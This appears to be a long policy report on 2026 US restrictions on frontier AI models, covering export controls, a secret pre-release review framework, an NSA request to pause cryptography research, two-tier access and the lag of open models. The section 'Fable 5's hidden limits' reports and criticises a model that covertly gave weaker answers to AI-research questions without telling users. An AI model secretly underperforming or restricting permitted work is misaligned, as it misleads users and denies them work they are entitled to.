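The suspicion of partisanship has a longer history. According to Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic in late February to give the military broader access to its Claude models or lose a $200 million contract. Anthropic refused to let Claude be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. After the June shutdown, Transformer's commentator found it hard to tell whether the government was worried about safety or wanted to crush a company it disliked. However, the original warning came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, not from a political opponent.

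### Licensing in practice

The government soon put pressure on OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, too. On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a few organisations that the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default", but thought cooperation was the best way to get the models to more people.

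This makes revenge on Anthropic a less convincing explanation for the June shutdown but doesn't rule it out. The two companies also got different treatment. OpenAI held back unreleased models, while Anthropic had to take a model away from existing customers.

Several observers called the result a licensing system in practice. For a time, giving foreigners access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did require a license. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls, he wrote that "a license is no longer required" to export the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. His statement also covered "deemed exports", in which a company gives a foreigner inside the United States access to controlled technology. The label fits GPT-5.6 less exactly because OpenAI agreed to a request, though refusing must have looked risky after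 what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier.

The legal basis for the June directive was also doubtful. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog calls export-control law a strained fit. One problem is that the text a foreigner might get from a model doesn't exist until the model writes it, and the Commerce Department's export bureau has said that potential access alone doesn't count as a release. The bureau could in principle have put the models on its list of controlled items instead, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the Biden-era rule that would have created a category for model weights.

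Just Security, a legal journal, published an analysis arguing that courts would quickly block any mandatory permit system not authorized by statute. That may be right, but the prospect of a court ruling was little help to Anthropic when it received an order on a Friday evening, and the company obeyed within hours and then negotiated.

Critics with very different politics objected to the government's actions. The Brennan Center (2026), a liberal legal institute, called the ban on foreign users "chaotic" and a possible preview of how the administration would regulate AI. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* quoted Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute, who predicted "something far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's policy. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that some people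 in the industry wanted to return to Biden-style regulation.

The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, and Anthropic would both object to the June directive, but they prefer different alternatives. The institute prefers that developers voluntarily share new models with CAISI a few weeks before release. Anthropic wants a law that lets the government block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and the institute would object to that law too.

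### The framework that officials won't publish

Officials finished the voluntary framework around the start of August and went through it with companies on 4 August, but decided not to publish it. According to sources cited in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, but doesn't clearly define either. During the review, developers would have to keep a model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access and log everyone who used it. It was unclear who would count as a "trusted partner" with early access.

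Secrecy could also make the scheme less effective. Semafor reports that companies that weren't in the briefings might not join because they didn't know enough about it. Officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they carried out the June order, according to a Wall Street Journal story described in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. As a result, the public couldn't see the rules or new test results.

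Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September. In *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), the group says it wants rigorous testing of frontier models but objects that the executive branch is choosing which companies may release products, and which customers may use them, with no oversight from Congress or the public. It also accuses the administration of playing companies off against one another and retaliating against AI companies that restrict how their technology is used.

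On 30 October, the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of the 30 records (60 pages) it had found on the White House's framework for reviewing AI models before release. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that one was a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to produce the key documents despite reaching an agreement with Protect Democracy in September.

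The office withheld the framework under three exemptions, which protect classified information, information that another law keeps secret, and privileged communications within government. Officials have a good reason to classify the questions in a test of hacking ability, because attackers could learn from them. They have a much less obvious need to hide how a company can object to a decision, or which kinds of model the scheme covers. They had already discussed the framework with private companies, so at least some of its contents were known outside government.

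### The argument from official discretion

The events of 2026 strengthen a more general argument against pre-release review:

1. Review gives officials discretion over which models people may use.
2. Officials can use that discretion for political or commercial ends.
3. Those affected can't appeal in time.
4. So review is worse than no review.

The James Madison Institute warns that a regulatory choke point "will inevitably become a tool of political power". Even if today's officials are honest, they can't ensure that their successors will be.

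The law determines how much discretion officials get. Congress could list the dangers that justify blocking a model and publish the level of capability that counts as too dangerous, while keeping the test questions secret. Schools similarly publish a syllabus but not the exam.

Anthropic's proposed scale for jailbreaks shows what published criteria might look like. It would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion. Anthropic proposed the scale after the shutdown, so we should expect it to suit the company. But with an agreed scale, officials would at least have had to explain where they disagreed. They would still need some judgement, because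 no law can list dangers nobody has thought of.

Independent testers would make political misuse harder. If an official could block a model only after outside testers had found a serious danger, the official would need the testers' help to punish a company. This works only if neither the White House nor the company can fire the testers or cut their pay. Congress would also have to apply the same tests to every frontier developer, since an official can favour one company just by delaying its rivals.

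The point about appeals is the most convincing part of the argument under the current system. The White House order creates no rights that a company can enforce in court. This clause is standard in executive orders, but it leaves a developer with no appeal inside the scheme. Most of the damage from a delay can also happen before a judge rules. A 19-day shutdown uses up about a fifth of a company's three-month lead over its rivals.

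American courts have dealt with a similar problem in film censorship. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a censorship board had to act quickly, and that if it wanted to ban a film, the board, not the cinema, had to go to court and prove its case. The court hearing the case then had to rule promptly. An AI law could set similar rules, for example by giving the reviewer 30 days, allowing the release if the reviewer missed the deadline, and requiring a court ruling within two weeks if the government wanted to block the model.

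But an understaffed agency could then let a dangerous model through by falling behind. If the developer had published the weights, no later ruling could bring them back. Some safety advocates already criticise Anthropic's draft bill for making the government go to court before it can block a model. Stronger safeguards against officials abusing their power also make it harder for well-meaning officials to act, and no deadline completely avoids this.

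Even if the first three steps were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because if the government doesn't decide which models are released, someone else has to. When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos in April, the company chose who could use it, and rejected applicants had no court to appeal to. People who fear arbitrary decisions by government should also worry about arbitrary decisions by companies, although a company has less power, since it can withhold only its own models and customers can try a competitor.

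Rejecting a review law also wouldn't stop officials from intervening. The Commerce Department acted on 12 June under existing export-control law, without any statute on pre-release review. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes the administration's approach as case-by-case interventions without clear rules. Developers will probably continue to face such interventions if Congress does nothing.

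Critics can reply that legal safeguards help only if officials obey them. An administration that stretches export-control law might stretch a review law too, and it would have a new agency to help. This is a good reason for Congress to make the new process the only way to block a commercial release, with quick access to the courts if officials try another route. The case for passing no law at all is weaker, since officials have already shown they can intervene without one.

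### The request to pause cryptography research

In December 2026, the argument spread from releasing models to doing research with them. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, and both companies told the government. The New York Times then reported that the NSA had asked the companies to pause this research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

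VandeHei (2026) also reports, in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, a request to pause, but says it is unclear whether all the companies paused. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work. Barrett (2026) reports in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the NSA has since disputed the reports, so it is uncertain exactly what the agency asked for.

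In their joint statement of 5 December, published by Anthropic (2026), the companies announced no pause and said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies defended their research, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. But they restricted access to the findings, named no affected algorithm and decided not to publish their methods, as The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports.

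The day before, Shafi Goldwasser, a prize-winning cryptographer at MIT, had argued against slowing such research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports careful disclosure but warns that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Experts trust an encryption method because many people have tried to break it and failed. If people stop trying, experts may keep trusting a method that a foreign government has already broken.

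Whether a pause makes sense depends mainly on how China would most likely learn of a weakness. If it would have to steal the discovery from an American company, doing less research would leave less to steal. If Chinese researchers would soon find the weakness themselves, a pause would give defenders less warning. Goldwasser's argument is stronger in the second case, which seems more likely as models improve everywhere. Better security at the companies would also reduce the risk of theft without stopping the research.

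The request is also relevant to the fear that the state will keep powerful AI for itself. The NSA protects American systems but also breaks into foreign ones, so it can benefit from a weakness that nobody else knows about. It kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for its own use, until hackers leaked its tool for exploiting the flaw and others used the tool in the WannaCry attack of 2017. This time, however, the NSA publicly told organisations to move to post-quantum encryption immediately, which it would be unlikely to do if it wanted to exploit the weaknesses for as long as possible.

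There is better evidence that the government wants early access for its own staff. The Congressional Research Service reports that on 5 June, Trump directed national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". That doesn't require keeping the models from anyone else, but under the voluntary scheme, officials could have a model for up to 30 days before even the trusted partners got it.

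VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and he compares the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime". But he approves of the government's work on encryption, calling it "smart, proactive thinking". He may well be right, since publishing too much about encryption could help attackers. However, outsiders cannot tell whether the rejected models were dangerous or whether officials treated every company alike.

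### Polls on speech and overreach

So far there is less evidence for the complaint about speech than for the one about secrecy. The June order covers models with advanced cyber capabilities, and the dispute over Fable 5 was about hacking, not political opinions. Still, an official who can delay a release could privately ask a company to change how its model talks about the president. Trump already tried to influence what models say in July 2025, when he ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his standard of ideological neutrality.

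Many Americans worry about this kind of control. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, surveyed 1,000 Americans on 20–27 January 2026. In FIRE's *Americans overwhelmingly want free speech protected in AI regulation* (2026), 72% were at least somewhat concerned about the everyday use of AI and 72% about government regulating human expression made with AI, so at least 44% had both concerns. The same share, 72%, worried that laws on AI-generated content could suppress criticism of elected officials, including 41% who were very or extremely concerned.

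These questions were about laws on AI-made content, such as fake videos of politicians, so the answers are weak evidence of what people think about safety tests. A person could oppose a ban on political deepfakes and still want the government to check whether a model can help someone make a bioweapon. "At least somewhat concerned" also includes people with only mild concern.

Earlier FIRE polling shows that these views are unsettled. In one survey, 77% of voters thought free speech should be the government's main priority in making AI laws, but 74% thought protecting people from misinformation was more important than protecting free speech. At least 51% must have agreed with both statements, which contradict each other. When FIRE made voters choose, 47% chose protecting free speech in politics and 37% chose stopping deceptive content.

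The best evidence on whether the public sees government action against an AI company as overreach is a poll about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 adults online on 25 February 2026 for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 47% considered penalising Anthropic government overreach, while 29% thought it necessary for national security.

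Among people who knew about the dispute, the figures were 50% and 35%. The think tank's press release misleadingly attributes these higher figures to "Americans" in general, although 56% of the sample had heard little or nothing about the dispute. Among Republicans who knew about it, 44% called the penalties necessary and 39% called them overreach. Republicans were also more willing than Democrats to use government power in other ways. For example, 54% supported using emergency laws to force AI companies to comply, compared with 28% of Democrats.

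In March, Change Research found similar sympathy for Anthropic among 1,541 registered voters, nearly half of whom sided with the company over Hegseth. But both polls were taken before the June shutdown, and they were about permitted military uses of a model rather than public access to it.

The Pentagon wanted fewer limits on the technology, and Anthropic wanted to keep the existing ones. In the Morning Consult poll, 53% said companies should be allowed to restrict how others use their technology, while 29% said they should have to give the military full access. But in Verasight's later poll, far more people wanted the government to have the final say on safety than wanted the company to have it. Perhaps many Americans side with whoever seems more cautious. If so, they could support the government when it blocks a dangerous model and oppose it when it punishes a company for setting limits.

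## The fear of two-tier access

Even if officials judged every model fairly, someone would still have to decide who gets to use a model before the public does. Developers usually keep using a model they withhold from the public, and often share it with chosen partners. Some critics fear that this will create two classes of user, with companies and governments getting further ahead while everyone else waits.

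### Who can get in, and how long the rest must wait

Two-tier access means that selected people or institutions may use stronger models than everyone else. A high price also keeps people out, but anyone who pays can get in without being selected. When someone chooses who gets access, the most important questions are whether excluded people can ever qualify and how long the exclusion lasts.

| Arrangement | Example | Can excluded people qualify? | How long it lasts |
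|---|---|---|---|
| High price | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the ordinary ChatGPT window, from $100 a month | Yes, by paying | Until the price falls |
| Staged release | GPT-5.6, offered first to about 20 partners | Only by waiting | 13 days |
| Invitation | Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 | Only if Anthropic picks them | No end date at the start |
| Vetted access for particular skills | Claude Mythos 5.2, for cybersecurity and biology | Yes, if they do suitable work and pass the checks | No end date |
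| Exclusion by nationality | The June 2026 export controls on Claude models | Only with a government licence | 19 days |

The most worrying arrangement would be permanent restricted access that people can't apply for. Mythos Preview came closest to this when it launched. Excluding people by nationality is harsh, but in this case it was brief. Vetted access has lasted much longer, but people can apply for it.

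### The argument about power

The argument against two-tier access goes roughly like this:

1. Stronger models give their users an economic and political advantage.
2. Safety restrictions exempt AI companies, governments and their chosen partners.
3. The advantage grows while everyone else waits.
4. So the restrictions entrench people who are already powerful.

Insiders have made versions of this argument too. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, wrote in June 2026 that concentrating these capabilities slows scientific progress and is "net negative for humanity" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). OpenAI objected the same month, in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), that the government's early-access process "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders, and global partners".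 OpenAI makes money from those users, and ten weeks later it launched its next model to a limited group first.

The economic part of the first step is plausible. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. Claude Fable 5.2 did so 41.3% of the time, and its predecessor, Fable 5.1, did so 17.9% of the time. A business limited to the older model could therefore hand over fewer than half as many of these projects to AI.

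There is less evidence for a political advantage, but hacking, the skill developers have restricted most, is useful to a state that wants to spy on its rivals or critics. However, governments don't always take an advantage they are offered. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that in September the Pentagon reaffirmed its own ban on Mythos.

### From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos

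Developers were holding back models years before the US government asked them to. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could write several paragraphs of fairly convincing prose. Fearing that people would use the model for fake news and spam, OpenAI withheld the full version. It published a small version at once, larger ones in May and August, and the full model on 5 November, by which time it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

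GPT-2 had little commercial value, so most people probably lost little by waiting for it. OpenAI eventually gave everyone the same model it had, without filters or an application form.

Claude Mythos Preview was far more valuable. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 partners access to it through Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws by early June, and the company was adding about 150 organisations. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people.

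Choosing partners this way makes sense for preventing disasters, but it favours large institutions. Although some partners are non-profits that maintain widely used code, a ten-person company with an insecure app would have had little chance of joining. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need the most advanced cyber tools, but with about 200 partners, it had reached at most one in a thousand of them.

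Anthropic released a version of the model, Fable 5, to the public on 9 June with filters for cybersecurity and biology. Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that less than three months earlier, the company had thought no existing safeguards were good enough.

The filters made little difference to most people. Anthropic's early data, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, showed that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions never fell back to a weaker model. In those sessions, Fable 5 performed about as well as the restricted Mythos 5. But security researchers and biologists probably accounted for a disproportionate share of the rest. Someone who looks for software flaws all day could trigger the filters constantly.

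### Fable 5's hidden limits

The restriction on AI research caused the most anger. Anthropic designed Fable 5 to give weaker help with cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. When a question about hacking triggered a filter, the user saw a notice and got an answer from a less powerful model, but users whose questions about AI development triggered one got a worse answer without any notice. Anthropic had disclosed this in one paragraph of a 319-page safety document.

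Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. That figure is a poor measure of how the limits would affect competition, because the affected requests would come from the people most likely to build a rival model.

Within hours, researchers who usually disagree with one another were protesting. Goldman quotes several of them:

- Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to cutting-edge models in such an underhand way.
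- Jeremy Howard, of the non-profit research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried. The frontier would therefore advance anyway, and the imbalance of power would grow.
- Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs".

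Secrecy made the restriction much worse. Researchers who get a refusal can try another company's model, but those who get a secretly weakened answer may conclude that a good idea doesn't work.

Anthropic apologised the day after the release and promised to make the limits visible, but it did not remove them. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop this category of refusals.

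There is a safety case for such limits. Anthropic said they would avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break its terms of use, which should make some sense to anyone who thinks the AI race is already too fast. But the same reasoning applies to Anthropic's own research, and the 14-day wait it later agreed to try hardly makes up for the difference in treatment. This is the clearest case in 2026 of a developer exempting itself from a restriction it placed on others.

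### The Astra launch

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, many paying customers couldn't use it, for safety and other reasons.

Astra was the first model to reach the "critical" level of cyber capability in OpenAI's safety framework. This means it might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI first offered the model to a limited set of organisations through a programme called Daybreak Access. The company planned to keep the strongest cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers even after the general release.

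The general release followed quickly. Some subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, one of OpenAI's cheaper paid plans, apparently got Astra as early as 4 September. Businesses could use it through Amazon's cloud service from 8 September, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026).

But Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra is on ChatGPT Plus, but only in Work and Codex* reported that Plus subscribers could use Astra only in Work, an agent for longer jobs, and Codex, a programming tool. Individuals needed a plan costing at least $100 a month to use it in the ordinary chat window, where they were allowed 50 messages a week. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the rollout "messy", and the company compensated paying users for each day they waited. A spokesperson also mentioned a shortage of computing power, since Astra was a very large model.

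Someone who couldn't open Astra on 3 September had no easy way to tell whether the cause was safety, price or a shortage of chips. The safety delay soon ended, but price continued to limit access. When OpenAI brought its GPT-6 family to the main chat window in October, free users got a smaller model called GPT-6 Luna, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). Astra stayed in the more expensive plans.

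### One model under two names

In November 2026 Anthropic released a single model as two products. Anyone with a paid plan can use Fable 5.2, but organisations have to apply for Mythos 5.2. Both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), so the division between them isn't based on price.

Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are almost identical for most work. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable 74.6% on a test of scientific research by AI agents. The difference comes from tasks where Fable's filters intervened.

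In the restricted fields, Fable users can be much worse off. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that most Claude apps send flagged questions to older models, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. Security teams and life scientists whose work suffers can apply to have the filters adjusted. But Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 only to vetted organisations, so a hobbyist bug hunter may struggle to qualify.

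Some customers can also benefit from the restricted models without using them directly. Claude Security, which scans a customer's code for flaws and suggests fixes, now runs on Mythos 5.2. OpenAI's Codex Security Cloud does something similar with models that customers can't use outside that product. This seems like a good compromise for a company that only wants to protect its own software, though it is less useful to an independent researcher with a new idea.

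### Are the gaps growing?

For ordinary use the gap has shrunk, but for the restricted skills it has lasted eight months and has no end date.

| Model | First access or announcement | General access | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full version | 14 February 2019 | 5 November 2019 | 264 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, followed by Fable 5 | 7 April 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 63 |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June 2026 | 9 July 2026 | 13 |
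| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 8 September 2026 | 5 |
| Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 9 November 2026 | 0 |
| Mythos models without Fable's filters | 7 April 2026 | None by 5 December 2026 | 242 so far |

GPT-5.6's general release date comes from Notebookcheck's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 is here* (2026). Fable 5's 63-day wait doesn't include the 19 days in June when Anthropic had withdrawn it. With those days, the public waited 82 days in total.

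Four launches by two companies aren't enough to establish a trend, and the wait fell from 63 days to zero partly because of how the products were divided. Anthropic could release Fable 5.2 to everyone at once because it had moved the dangerous skills into a separate product. A developer with better filters can release a model to the public sooner while still withholding some skills indefinitely.

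The table also leaves out the time when only the developer, and perhaps the government, had a model. OpenAI slowed Astra's release to do more safety tests, so its staff must have had the model for some time before September. Developers rarely publish when this internal access began, though for AI research it probably matters more than the head start partners get. The public's wait could lengthen again, since Anthropic said in November that it would not make new frontier models generally available until its misuse filters improved.

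### How much a short wait is worth

Suppose a new model lets a company work 20% faster than a rival without it. If the rival has to wait five days for access, the company gains one extra day of work. A 13-day wait gives it 2.6 extra days, and a 63-day wait almost 13. The lead stops growing once the rival has the model too. That is a real advantage, but in most industries it wouldn't entrench the company.

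Short waits matter more if the same partners always get access first. If they received four new models a year, each 13 days early, they would have a better model than everyone else for 52 days, or about one-seventh of the year.

An advantage can also compound. If a developer uses its AI to help build the next one, and its research gets 10% faster every month, that research will be 77% faster after six months (1.1⁶ ≈ 1.77). A rival that starts later could find it very hard to catch up. The claim that the advantage grows is therefore much more convincing for AI research than for work such as accounting, so limits like those in Fable 5 deserve more suspicion than a five-day delay.

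### Do defenders need a head start?

Supporters of restricted access reply that security teams need time to fix flaws before attackers can find them. Willison (2026) accepted this argument in April, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Two months later, he criticised the limits on AI research.

The reply is strong for cybersecurity because people without access to Mythos benefit too. If a partner fixes a flaw in a web browser, everyone who installs the update is safer. In June, Anthropic expected that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. Opening Mythos to everyone at once would have given it to attackers at the same time as defenders.

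But a head start helps only if defenders use it to fix flaws. Anthropic reports that finding flaws now takes less time than checking, disclosing and patching them. Astra's five-day delay can't have allowed much patching, so the lasting limit on its strongest cyber capabilities probably did more for safety.

Competition can also shorten defenders' head start. On 26 June, 80 days after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with it on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, while using about a third as many output tokens. One benchmark doesn't show that the two models are equal, and OpenAI released Sol with safeguards. Still, a developer that restricts a model to give defenders time should say what has to happen before the restriction ends, because otherwise it could use every new model to justify a new restriction.

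The argument for a head start also doesn't justify every restriction. Software companies need time to patch their products before criminals get a better hacking tool, but that is no reason to deny a start-up help with training a language model.

### Price and computing power

Another reply is that AI already has many tiers, and safety rules created few of them. ChatGPT plans range from free to $500 a month, and only the $500 plan includes the fastest version of Astra. A shortage of computing power can also create tiers. OpenAI planned an unusually fast version of GPT-5.6 Sol for July and said it would initially limit access to select customers while it expanded capacity.

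Abolishing safety restrictions would not make access equal, because price keeps far more people from the best models than vetting does. Free ChatGPT users would still not have Astra, and a large company could still afford to run a thousand copies of a model while a small one could afford ten.

The fact that price already limits access is a weaker defence of the restrictions themselves, because one inequality doesn't justify another. People can save up for a subscription, and prices often fall. Fable 5.2, for example, costs 20% less per token than Fable 5.1 did. But users couldn't buy a place in the Astra queue, since OpenAI told them that buying credits would not give them early access. Pricing also doesn't let an official or executive choose among customers. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) reports that the US government approved each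 of the first GPT-5.6 partners individually, although OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government who was taking part.

### People outside the United States

Foreigners have the most reason to fear two-tier access, because the leading developers of closed models are American, and so are the officials who can restrict access. Foreigners can't vote those officials out. The June export controls explicitly excluded foreigners, and American organisations were the first to regain access to Mythos 5.

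Anthropic's own choices have been more international. The 150 organisations it added to Project Glasswing are based in more than 15 countries, and it says it wants to reach many more. Most countries still have no organisation in the new group, though their people benefit when a partner fixes software they use.

Other programmes favour Americans for less obvious reasons. In October OpenAI offered approved academic laboratories up to 30 free ChatGPT seats for life-science research, but only laboratories at US universities could apply. Access to its specialised GPT-Rosalind model required separate vetting. OpenAI also left out Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom when it launched "dots", a kind of always-on agent powered by Astra. European regulation may be the cause, though OpenAI gave no reason in its release notes. Such gaps can close. In August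 OpenAI extended a ChatGPT feature called Computer History to the same countries.

Critics sometimes exaggerate the exclusion. The AI Downside's *OpenAI Launched GPT-6 Astra to Headlines, Not to Paying Users* (2026) claimed that Astra "didn't reach Europe at all". The blog meant that OpenAI offered no way to keep Astra's data within the EU. That is a serious problem for a European hospital or bank that must keep its data there, but it does not bar Europeans from using Astra.

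### What the public thinks is unknown

No published survey appears to have asked whether selected organisations should get stronger AI models before everyone else, or exclusively. The protests over Fable 5 show that the issue matters to AI researchers and developers, but they run into limits that most users never notice.

Polls about testing don't measure what people think of unequal access. Most Americans want government to review advanced models before release, but they may not realise that chosen partners can sometimes use a model while the public waits. A useful poll would ask people to choose between making everyone wait, which is fairer, and letting defenders go first, which may be safer.

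## The argument that open models make restrictions futile

If a developer denies people access to its strongest model, they can wait for another company to publish the weights of a comparable one, then run it themselves without anyone's approval. Some critics conclude that restricting closed models is pointless.

### Futile, or only temporary?

The argument goes like this:

1. An open-weight model will match the restricted model after some lag, L.
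2. Anyone can then get the open model, and nobody can recall it.
3. So the restriction only buys L.
4. L is worth less than the restriction costs.

People often say "restrictions do nothing" when they mean this, but that is a much stronger claim. It is true only if a comparable open model already exists, so that L is zero. Otherwise the restriction causes a delay, which can be enough to justify it. For example, some safes are rated to resist a burglar's tools for 30 minutes, which is enough time if the police arrive in ten.

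The argument also applies only to restrictions that keep a capability from people who would misuse it. If a test finds that a model lies to its users, fixing the model helps those users even if they could download other models.

### How far behind open models are

Researchers usually measure an open model's lag as the time between its release and the release of the first closed model that scored at least as well. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used this method and found a lag of 3.4 months for GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 on an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models.

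The result depends on which tests go into the index and how much each one counts. Epoch AI tries to reduce this problem in its Capabilities Index, explained in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Epoch estimates how hard each test is and how well it separates models of similar ability. It then gives each model the single score that best predicts its results on all the tests it took.

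Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models had been an average of four months behind the frontier on this index since January. The average gap was 8 points, about as much as OpenAI gained between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which took more than eight months. A four-month lag can therefore mean a large difference in ability when the frontier is moving fast.

Government evaluators have tended to find longer lags. In May, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put China's DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models. It used nine benchmarks in five fields. Two of the benchmarks had unpublished questions, which are harder for developers to train for.

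Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, ranging from novice to expert level, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step job that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it had fewer simulations than short tasks.

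| Source | Open model | Ability tested | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best available | General | About 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best available | General | 4 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 | Five fields | About 8 |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General (Artificial Analysis) | 3.4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | General (Artificial Analysis) | About 1.5 |
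| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | General (Epoch's index) | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

The lag is somewhere between six weeks and eight months, depending mostly on the test. It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's figure for hacking fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026, but Epoch's figure for general ability rose slightly.

These estimates all measure how long the best open models took to match earlier closed models. The futility argument depends on a forecast of how long open models will take to match the closed model that someone wants to restrict today. They may take longer than before if that model was an unusually big advance. Based on past trends, scaling01 expected Moonshot AI and Z.ai to match the general ability of Claude Mythos Preview about nine months after its announcement in April 2026. The trend for Chinese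 models as a whole gave 11 months. AISI warned that its own results don't predict whether open models will repeat the jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview made.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3, which appeared in mid-July 2026, persuaded many people that the lag had almost gone. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) noted that K3 had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding, the building of web pages and apps, on the rankings of the evaluator Arena. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

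Moonshot AI claimed less in its announcement, *Kimi K3*, where it conceded that the model's overall performance still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Still, K3, which anyone can download, beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot first published, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12.

K3 did much worse at hacking. CAISI (2026) and AISI tested it together, switching off the American models' safeguards so that refusals wouldn't lower their scores.

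| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps completed in the 32-step network attack, on average | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in 10 attempts | — | 1 | 6 or 7 |
| Browser flaws turned into full control of the program, out of 41 | — | 0 | 20 |

*A dash means that the source gives no figure.*

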